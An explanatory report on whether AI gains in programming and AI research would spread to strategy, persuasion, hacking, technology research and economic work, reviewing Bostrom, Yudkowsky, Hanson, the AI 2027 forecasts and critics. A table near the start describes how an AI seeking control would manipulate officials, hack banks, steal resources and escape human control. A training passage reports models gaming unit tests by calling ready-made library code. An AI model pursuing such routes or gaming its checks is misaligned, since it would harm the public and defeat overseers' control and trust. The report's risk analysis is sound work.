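# Whether self-reinforcing improvements in AI programming ability would spread to strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research and economic work

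## What the question asks

AI systems now write much of the code that goes into the next AI systems. A gain in their programming ability can therefore speed up the work that produces the next gain, and if AI systems take on the research as well as the coding, the process may become self-reinforcing. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It would produce systems that are very good at programming. This report asks whether those systems would also be very good at strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research and economic work. People who agree that recursive self-improvement is likely still disagree about this. The answer matters because a superb automated programmer with a poor grasp of strategy and people would pose different dangers, and offer different benefits, from a system that outdoes humans at everything.

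### The six skills

The usual starting point is chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is, by definition, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Bostrom lists the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the researcher Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter for an online reading group, describes how such an AI would use each ability. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), a paper on engineering requirements, has more on what the abilities consist of.

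| Skill | What it consists of | Use to an AI seeking control | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making AI systems, itself included, more capable | Bootstrapping its own intelligence | Finding a training method that gets a better model out of the same computers |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, working out how to reach distant goals | Overcoming opposition | Planning a ten-year entry into a market where rivals will fight back |
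| Social manipulation | Modelling people and persuading them | Escaping human control, winning support | Talking a wavering regulator into dropping an inquiry |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; escaping control | Breaking into a bank's payment system |
| Technology research | Modelling and designing advanced technologies | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Designing a battery that holds twice the charge |
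| Economic productivity | Doing work that people will pay for | Earning money to spend on the rest of the plan | Running a freight company at a profit |

This is a list of abilities that would be useful, not a theory of how minds divide into parts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had objected to Bostrom's book, arguing that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that the list reflects why Bostrom cares about intelligence, which is its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that any kinds of intelligence he left out presumably matter less for those purposes.

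Bostrom calls these six skills "superpowers". As Grace reports it, an AI has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that only matched the best human hackers would fall well short of that but would still matter a great deal, so human experts are a more useful standard for judging whether improvements spread.

Intelligence amplification stands apart from the other five because it is the one that feeds its own growth. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, sets out Bostrom's reasoning as an equation:

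dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of the system, O ("optimization power") is the effort going into improving it, and R ("recalcitrance") is its resistance to improvement. Once the AI does part of the improving, O rises with I and can be written as αI + β, where αI is the AI's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially, which the literature calls an "intelligence explosion". Benthall objects that R may rise too, because the easy improvements come first. If R also rises linearly with I, then I approaches linear growth instead of growing exponentially.

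None of the other five skills appears in the equation. Benthall himself says that an intelligence explosion needs only the abilities that concern augmenting intelligence. An AI could therefore, in principle, go through the loop many times and still negotiate badly. Whether the loop would run away is a separate debate.

The equation also treats intelligence as one number. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he treats intelligence as a collection of separate skills in some places and as a single quantity in others. Improvements would spread automatically if intelligence were a single quantity, because raising it would raise every skill. If it is a collection, an AI might become very good at one skill without improving at the rest.

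### How a model learns, and why code is easy to check

Programming ability helps improve AI systems because they are software, and people build them by writing more software. Current training methods also suit programming unusually well. The reason lies in how developers train language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. Because the collection covers nearly everything people write about, the model learns something about nearly every subject, including contract law, organic chemistry, sales patter and Python. But pretraining teaches it how such text usually continues, which is not the same as teaching it to complete tasks.

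Later stages train the model on tasks. In an older method, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (a "reward model") to imitate those preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no reward model. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes the score as coming from a grader or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. This kind of reinforcement learning was the last stage of training for Tülu 3, an openly documented model.

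The check itself can be very simple. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fits one into fewer than thirty lines of Python. The script saves the model's code and the tests in a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1 if they pass, and 0 if any fails or if three seconds run out. (A real system would need far better protection against harmful code, as the textbook warns.)

The training method then uses these ones and zeros to update the model. In GRPO, a common choice, the model attempts the same task several times, and the update makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely in future. Suppose the model passes two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below, and the update shifts the model towards what it did in the two passes. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model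 learns nothing from them. The tasks therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can already do, and developers need a great many of them.

Code meets these demands better than almost anything else. A computer can run a program in seconds, repeatedly, without supervision and at almost no cost. Exercises are also plentiful. *CodeMidas* (2026) builds them from existing code, generates the tests automatically, and trains with GRPO on whether the tests pass. Mathematics shares some of these advantages because answers can be checked against known solutions. Persuasion and strategy are harder to test, since a speech needs listeners and a long-term strategy can take a decade to show results.

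Code is easy to check, but the checks are imperfect, though many other skills have hardly any. A test suite covers only a fraction of the inputs a program might meet, so a model's code can pass it and still be wrong on the others, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. Models also find ways to pass without doing the task. In *TritonRL* (2025), models that were meant to write custom kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, called ready-made functions from a standard library instead and still passed the tests. Formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification, closes the gap in coverage. The bottleneck is supplying the specification and, usually, extra material for the proof. False passes are a worse problem with learned reward models, because these only approximate correctness and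 a model under training drifts towards answers that score well without being right.

### Programming is not the whole of AI research

AI research ability means skill at all the work of AI research, including programming. Much of that work is judging whether a program is worth writing, which can't be settled by testing whether the program works. For example, a researcher who suspects that a different mix of training data would produce a better model needs programming skill to write the code for the experiment. The researcher also has to decide whether to spend scarce computing time on this idea ahead of forty others, design a version small enough to run in the time available, judge whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one, and notice if the gain came from test questions that had leaked into the training data. Skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from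 them is called research taste.

Some AI research can be checked automatically, because developers can train the new model and score it. But a check like this may tie up many chips for days, while a unit test takes seconds. Extending AI's programming ability to AI research is therefore already a case of spread. The self-reinforcing loop depends on it, because AI systems that could only write code to order would speed up human researchers without replacing them.

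### Three routes by which skill could spread

Improvement in programming or AI research could lead to improvement in other areas by more than one route. People arguing about whether it would spread often mistake evidence about one route for evidence about all of them.

Transfer happens when training a single model on one kind of task directly makes it better at another. A model trained to find faults in programs might, without further training, get better at finding the clause that undermines a contract. Benthall gives a reason to expect some transfer. Hacking depends partly on predicting computer networks, and social manipulation partly on predicting people, so a better general predictor should improve at both. But he also says that good prediction requires data about the thing being predicted, which an AI can't get just by rewriting itself.

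In directed training, a developer, human or AI, deliberately trains a model in a further skill. For example, automated programmers might build a thousand simulated negotiations, with opponents and a scoring rule, and have a model practise in them. Such a set of tasks, with tools and an automatic score, is called a training environment. Grace's summary of chapter 6 briefly mentions the same idea, that an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom had already distinguished in chapter 3 between what a system can do as it stands (its "direct reach") and what it could do by first building something else (its "indirect reach"). A good part of the dispute is about whether indirect reach includes every skill, and how soon.

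A developer can also put off directed training. A participant in the reading group suggested that it might make sense for a self-improving AI to learn only amplification until its design had settled, because each redesign could erase its other skills. Those skills would then lag for a while by choice, even if they were easy to acquire.

In conversion, the AI uses one skill to obtain what another would have given it. An AI that is poor at business but excellent at hacking can steal the money it could not earn. The discussion under *Superintelligence 8* gives several examples. An AI with superb social manipulation skills could recruit human AI researchers to make up for its own lack of research ability. An AI skilled at hacking or economic work could obtain a lot of money and, with ordinary human social skills, might recruit the same researchers. An AI skilled at technology research would also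 be economically productive, given a basic ability to navigate the economy.

These exchanges have limits. Most of them require a modest amount of some other skill, and they depend on how everyone else responds. When one participant imagined a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth, another answered that governments would sooner close the stock markets permanently than tolerate it. An exchange also doesn't improve the skill it substitutes for. An AI that steals money has the money but is no better at business, so a test of business skill would show no change.

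### What counts as a lag

Lag is the time between an AI reaching a given level in programming, relative to human experts, and reaching that level in another skill. If models match a typical professional negotiator eighteen months after they match a typical professional programmer, the lag at that level is eighteen months. The lag could be longer or shorter at the level of the world's best, and for some skills it could be negative, meaning AI reaches that level in the other skill first.

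A lag measured in months can understate the difference in ability when progress speeds up. Suppose AI's negotiating ability stays one year behind its programming ability. At an ordinary pace, that is a modest difference. But if self-reinforcing improvement produces ten years' worth of ordinary progress in that year, the same lag leaves negotiating ten years' worth of progress behind. During that year, AI systems would be far better than human programmers but unremarkable as negotiators.

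Slow adoption can be mistaken for a lag in skill. A model may be able to do an insurance clerk's work long before any insurer lets it, because contracts, regulations and old computer systems stand in the way. These obstacles delay AI's effects on the economy, but they don't show that the ability is missing, and an AI acting on its own account might not need anyone's permission.

Another skill can seem to trail programming only because nobody has measured it well. Programming has large sets of automatically scored tasks, so progress shows up within days of a model's release, while persuasion and strategy have far fewer good tests. Poor measurement can also make programming look further ahead than it is. *CodeMidas* cites a study of SWE-bench, a well-known test in which models repair faults in real software, which found that its tests had accepted some incorrect repairs.

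### Three positions

One position is that an AI skilled at AI research would soon gain every other skill, because it could improve itself to add any skill it lacked.

Another possibility is that the other skills will lag, perhaps by a long way, because each needs its own practice and feedback, which the self-improvement loop in programming does not provide.

The third holds that developers, human or AI, must train for each skill deliberately, but that the skill can follow quickly once they do.

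## The view that skill at AI research soon brings every other skill

The older arguments for this view make different assumptions, and only one starts with an AI that lacks the other skills.

### Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he reasoned as follows:

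1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

By Good's definition, his machine already surpasses people at persuasion and strategy before it designs anything. His argument supports runaway improvement, but it gives no reason to expect broad ability from a machine that surpasses people only at designing software.

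Bostrom begins with something narrower. His argument in *Superintelligence* runs roughly like this:

1. An AI becomes better at AI design than its human programmers, and its ability climbs fast as it improves itself.
2. Persuasion, strategy and the rest are things that a suitably built and trained mind can do, so a good enough designer of minds can add whichever of them it lacks.
3. Skill at intelligence amplification therefore "enables the AI to develop all the other superpowers".

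Bostrom's conclusion depends on a claim about designers of minds that he leaves mostly unstated. The AI would act as its own developer and deliberately train itself in other skills, so the argument doesn't require skill at AI research to happen to transfer to other fields. But the argument gives no timescale, since "develop" could mean over a weekend or over a decade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues from human evolution, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and in many other places:

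1. Natural selection shaped human brains on problems such as making stone tools, finding food and handling rivals in a small band.
2. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they were good at particle physics or at running a central bank.
3. People do these things anyway, with much the same brains, while chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third of the size, do neither.
4. Much of what human brains gained must therefore be general, and useful on problems that never came up during their evolution.
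5. An AI good enough to do original AI research would probably have a lot of this general ability too, and could use it in science, politics or business.

This argument for transfer has a weakness. Human brains evolved partly to deal with other people, and their social and practical intelligence carried over to science. An AI that got its general ability from programming would have to transfer it in the opposite direction, to social and practical skills, and human evolution offers no example of that.

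### The AI 2027 forecast

Unlike these arguments, *AI 2027* includes a timeline. In this scenario, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI systems go from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind that timeline. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training afterwards.

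| Milestone | Meaning | Human-only time to the next milestone | Research speed-up | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the whole of the best researcher's job | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 |
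| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

(The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.)

"Human-only time" is how long the company's researchers would need to cross the gap without the new AI's help or more chips than before. The speed-up is how many times faster research on AI software goes with the AI's help than without it. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, that the human-only time is divided by the speed-up, so three years of human-only work at a speed-up of five takes three fifths of a year. He said the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about the human-only time.

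For the last gap the sum is 95 ÷ 250 = 0.38 years, which is under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives even less, 0.16 years or about two months, because the speed-up keeps rising towards 2,000 while the AI crosses the gap. If it rises exponentially, the time is

0.38 × (1 − 1/8) ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.16 years

where 8 is the ratio of 2,000 to 250.

At a speed-up of 250, 95 human-only years of work would take less than five months. This result depends heavily on the 95-year estimate. If the step were ten times harder, at 950 human-only years, it would take almost four years at the same speed-up. The 80% interval covers a much wider range than this tenfold difference. Its lower end, 2.4 human-only years, would take three and a half days, and its upper end would take 4,000 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress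 without more computing power would slow down dramatically before it reached superintelligence.

The 250-fold speed-up also has thin support. They asked friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times, with research taste accounting for 3.25 times. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as being above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Since 3.25 squared is a little over ten, they multiplied the superhuman researcher's speed-up of 25 by ten. The 25 is itself a judgement. Two estimates based on surveys gave 26 and 24, while a breakdown of the separate ways AI could help gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

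### Half a jump

Only part of the 95 years is for extending skill at AI research to other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance to superintelligence in "jumps", where one jump is the distance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They think the AI still has a bit less than one jump to go in AI research itself, because superintelligence requires more skill there too. They guess that extending that level of skill to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump.

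Their formula turns jumps into years by assuming that each jump multiplies the total amount of research done so far. In their central case it takes 15 years' worth of research to reach the superhuman AI researcher. A full jump multiplies this by 2.25, to about 34, and the difference is the 19 years in the table. Half a jump multiplies the total by 1.5. If the remaining gap in AI research is three quarters of a jump, crossing it brings the total to 62 years, and the half jump for everything else brings it to 93. Strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research and economic work would then cost about 31 human-only years between them, or some six weeks at a speed-up of 250. (The published figure of 95 years for both parts comes from a simulation over a wide range of inputs, after they had nudged the total distance up to 1.5 jumps.)

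Because jumps multiply, an error in their number compounds. If the half jump were five jumps, the same formula would give about 3,500 human-only years, or fourteen years at a speed-up of 250.

Only one sentence supports the half jump. They expect that for an AI extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains", especially if it was trained in environments designed to teach general skills. They took far more care over the much smaller step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the coder would already have the missing skills, or very nearly, a 55% chance that it would need new training environments, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem requiring new methods. They made no comparable estimate for the step that covers all the remaining skills at once, although the same three possibilities presumably apply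 to each of them.

A reader on an online forum made this complaint soon after publication, calling the step "under-argued" for something so important to the conclusion. The reader added that people who argue for an imminent intelligence explosion rarely say more about it. One of the forecasters agreed and replied that they hadn't got around to justifying the step thoroughly, but gave two reasons for believing it.

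One argument for this view is that long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress on a task over a very large number of steps, is a general skill. Lifland told AXRP that it includes noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, telling whether an approach is working, and switching if it isn't. A researcher with a two-year project needs all of this, and so does someone trying to get a bill through a legislature. Lifland thinks such skills matter more as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks mostly means learning many separate skills, he argues, whereas an AI that can do a hundred-year task has little left to learn before it can do a five-hundred-year one.

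The other reason is data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Once AI systems can learn from fewer examples than people need, they could learn the skills a new field requires very quickly.

The point about agency seems right. An AI that can't recover from its own mistakes will be bad at nearly every long task, so training that fixes this in research ought to help elsewhere, though it's harder to say how much. A negotiator needs persistence and a plan, but also a sense of what the other party will accept, and one can imagine an AI that is persistent and plans well but has little of that sense.

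Data efficiency would close that gap, but the AI might lack it when it first becomes a superhuman researcher. In the write-up of the AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo names data efficiency and continual learning (carrying on learning while in use) as the two most plausible limitations of current methods. He doubts that AI systems need either one to speed up AI research dramatically, and he expects breakthroughs of this sort to start soon after research speeds up. The AI could therefore be a superhuman researcher that learns other skills slowly until it discovers how to learn from less data. How long this lasts depends on how hard that discovery is.

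### How much is left to spread

Two critics from the research group Epoch, Erdil and Barnett, argued that automating AI research would require such a broad set of abilities that it might happen after most other work is automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it requires broad abilities, but they expect it to be automated early because companies have strong incentives to automate it first, the data is easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive. And if AI research does require broad abilities, an AI that has mastered it already has many of the abilities that other fields require.

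The same question came up in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast. One commenter thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. This startled the critique's author, who had understood the milestone to be much narrower. One of the forecast's authors was closer to the commenter's view, and expected automation to be less uneven than the critique assumed. He or she described research taste as "relatively domain-general", though expertise helps.

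The two readings can't both be true of the same milestone, and the choice between them matters a lot. On the broad reading, the half jump is easy because most of the spread to other skills has already happened. But the superhuman AI researcher is then harder to build, and AI systems' ability to write excellent code is a weaker guide to how close it is. On the narrow reading, the superhuman AI researcher arrives sooner, but more of the spread to other skills is still to come.

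The critique's title refers to Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance which states that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part was taking. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster. For a 250-fold speed-up, at most 0.4% of the work could stay at human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection, and they answer that the amount of work in research isn't fixed, because an AI that picks much better experiments needs fewer of them. It therefore saves time even on parts of the work that it can't do any faster. The critique's author later conceded that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones.

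The answer works well for AI research but less well for the half jump, because the 250 is an estimate of how much faster AI improves AI software, and the calculation applies it unchanged to learning every other skill. Suppose that just one of the 31 human-only years consisted of trials with real people, which no clever design could shorten. Six weeks would become a year and six weeks. People who think the other skills need their own practice data would dispute that a superb researcher could avoid such trials through better design.

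### The later model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a more elaborate model that has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human, which gives a superhuman AI researcher. The third is the intelligence explosion. The model now includes a milestone before superintelligence, a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. This milestone is less demanding than superintelligence and fits the question of spread better, since an AI could reach it without being vastly better than anyone at anything.

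Lifland described the core of the third stage to AXRP using two numbers, β and m. Getting ten times more out of the same chips requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10^β. That gain also makes the AI a better judge of experiments, which raises the rate of useful research by a factor of 10^m. If m is greater than β, each gain comes faster than the last, even without more chips. If β is 1.5, for example, a tenfold gain requires about 32 times as much accumulated research, so progress accelerates only if the gain makes research more than 32 times as productive.

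Neither number concerns persuasion or business. The model estimates the AI's skill at AI research and then converts that into general ability, a conversion the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". The new model therefore keeps the weakest step of the 2025 forecast, and most of its added sophistication is in the earlier steps.

The new model made the group less confident of a fast explosion. With Lifland's median settings, and with research taste as the only thing improving, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. After allowing for things the model leaves out, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance of doing so within three. The timing depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. In a note comparing their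 settings, the AI Futures Project reported that changing only this setting from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's increases the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. A revision in August 2026 also took into account that a new training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it, which made very fast explosions less likely.

### The forecasts of 2026

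The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

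*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then gave full intervals in August, assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029, with an interval from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Although the three share a model and argue about it constantly, Halstead and Lifland still can't rule out a wait of decades.

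METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already pointed out how much the original version of the model depends on judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one setting, which governs whether progress on longer tasks speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the group was also estimating the date in two other ways, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from company revenue, and got similar answers.

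The biggest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The model's most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of that happening by then. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there will be an AI that can match top experts at virtually everything, and so automate all white-collar work.

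The two milestones are close together in that forecast, so it evidently still puts the other skills only months behind AI research. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI research is accelerating, but it is little evidence of how soon the other skills would follow, because the estimate would be the same if automated researchers remained mediocre negotiators for years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, thinks the group may be going too far on dates. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he agrees with the group about what happens next. He says in one sentence of *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that such a researcher can build better AIs, "so you quickly end up with" one that beats the experts at everything.

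## The view that other skills lag because each needs its own practice

People who expect a long lag between AI's gains in programming and its gains in other skills think that being good at something mostly means knowing many particular things about it.

### Hanson on architecture and content

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 and again in 2011. They disagreed about how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture (its general design for learning and reasoning) and how much from its content (the knowledge and methods it has picked up). Yudkowsky thought a handful of deep insights into architecture might make an AI so good at general thinking that it would soon acquire any content it lacked. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that such insights are rare, and that future superintelligences will owe their breadth mainly to "vast mental content and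 computational resources".

He drew partly on economic research, which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Improvements that are useful across a wide range of activities are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that raised all of it would be an extraordinary exception. He also thought that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees by accumulating and sharing knowledge, without needing a big advance in brain design.

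Hanson argued the point again in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden explosion of ability in one AI project.) Intelligence, he wrote, is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and each task uses many separate mental "modules". This would explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if no single quantity lies behind their scores. Suppose two tests each draw on ten equally important modules, five of them shared, and all the modules vary independently from person to person. Scores on the two tests will then have a correlation of 0.5. On this view, an AI that wanted to be much better at learning in general would have to improve at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". Hanson compared expecting a single improvement to be enough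 to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will forge it as one object.

Hanson was arguing against the claim that one small project could overtake the whole world within weeks. His view of ability implies that some skills would lag behind others, but he wasn't arguing about a large company whose models start out trained on most of what people have written.

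The evidence since then favours each man on a different point. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated human skill count for little. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions both men made, points out that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a much messier game, needed human games to get started. Language models need an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson would have expected. But one general-purpose network learns both contract law and organic chemistry from the same training, without a separate module for each, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson also guessed that software might rival human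 abilities "in centuries", which was far too slow.

So content matters a great deal. AI can absorb it quickly once somebody has written it down, but unwritten content may still be an obstacle.

### Reed's isolated data centre

The fullest case that this missing content would hold AI back comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay published in May. Tom Reed supposes that AI systems have completely automated AI research, and that they work in a data centre largely cut off from the rest of the economy. He doesn't think they would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

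1. An AI can't get good at most things without practising them.
2. Developers lack the data for their models to practise most kinds of work. People have written plenty about the work, but they haven't left a record of doing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice doesn't help enough either, because an isolated AI can't tell whether it is really improving at a task it has no access to.
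5. Some of the data doesn't exist anywhere until people in a market make their choices.

AI systems would therefore become skilled in most fields only by doing the work. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in fifty years. But he expects getting there to require "laborious, painful and expensive deployment", and he admits that he would like this to be true.

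### Does every skill need its own practice?

The claim that an AI has to practise most things is empirical. Reed supports it by pointing to the unevenness of AI systems, which seem to be good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. For example, models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were not close to being able to work as lawyers. He also cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. The company says each one takes an engineer about a week and fixes a single failure noticed in a leading model.

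A supply chain of companies now builds environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Automating AI research doesn't require a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues that developers wouldn't be paying to train such skills into their models beforehand if they expected the models to pick them up by themselves.

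Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agrees, but points out that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist does a hundred other small tasks a day that call for judgement. He argues that people are worth employing because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

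Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, describes the same habits in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He says developers treat the popular tests of AI ability as training goals. They will pay anything from thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident," he writes. If a chart shows models improving on twenty tests together, it may therefore reflect twenty separate efforts.

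Some published training recipes fit this view because they train skills separately. According to Interconnects, the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 ran three specialist rounds of reinforcement learning, one of them for science and mathematics, and then combined the results in a single model. GLM-5 trained on reasoning, then agent work, then general tasks. Kimi K2.5, however, learned coding, vision, reasoning and agent work together. The later stages of training have also produced large gains. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so eighteen months of gains came from what the company did after pretraining.

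However, companies' purchases are weak evidence of what they believe, because they have products to sell this year. A model that handles Excel well is worth money even if a better learner will make that training pointless in two years. Patel himself grants that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools once instead of having every copy learn it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he also says developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks. A company that believed this would buy the same environments as one that thought each skill needed its own practice.

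Lambert gives a counterexample from his own work on Tülu 3, where he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and one case doesn't refute the premise that each skill needs its own practice, but it shows that practising one skill can improve others. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on others are a better guide to how far this happens than anyone's list of what each skill needs.

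### Writing about work and records of work

The second premise rests on a distinction between predicting text that describes a task and producing the steps that accomplish it. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which players have written a lot of strategy advice about. He found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could write compellingly about Dominion but wasn't great at playing it, and he thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good. He compares this to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of from games.

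Code is different because the work itself is text, and programmers have put vast amounts of it online, much of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours of labour to make up for its absence in training AI to program. He thinks most other work is in that position now. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a start-up's second big round of investment.

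The distinction holds, but the empirical claim is too sweeping. Court transcripts and parliamentary debates record people trying to persuade each other, often along with the verdict or vote. Hackers do much of their work in code, and a break-in either succeeds or fails. If the lag depends on whether the work itself takes place in text, persuasion and hacking should trail programming by less than running a factory does. Reed's premise therefore predicts a different lag for each skill rather than one wide gap between programming and everything else, and this prediction is more useful because it can be checked. Reed himself allows some exceptions, including parts of marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can learn from being its own customer.

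Developers can also create new records. Reed mentions that Anthropic could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this supports his view, because it would be slow and very expensive and would draw the company into the real economy. That seems fair, but it also means the lag depends partly on how much a company is willing to spend.

### Learning from fewer examples

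Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to learn new fields quickly once they need fewer examples than people do. Reed doubts this, partly because of how AI has improved so far. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who think developers have come to get more from the same amount of computing mostly because of better data, and much less because of better algorithms.

This evidence is slightly off the point, because a method could get more from the same amount of computing without getting more from the same number of examples. The record is a reason not to assume that a breakthrough is close, but it covers only human researchers working at human speed, so it can't show how hard the problem would be for a large number of much faster researchers.

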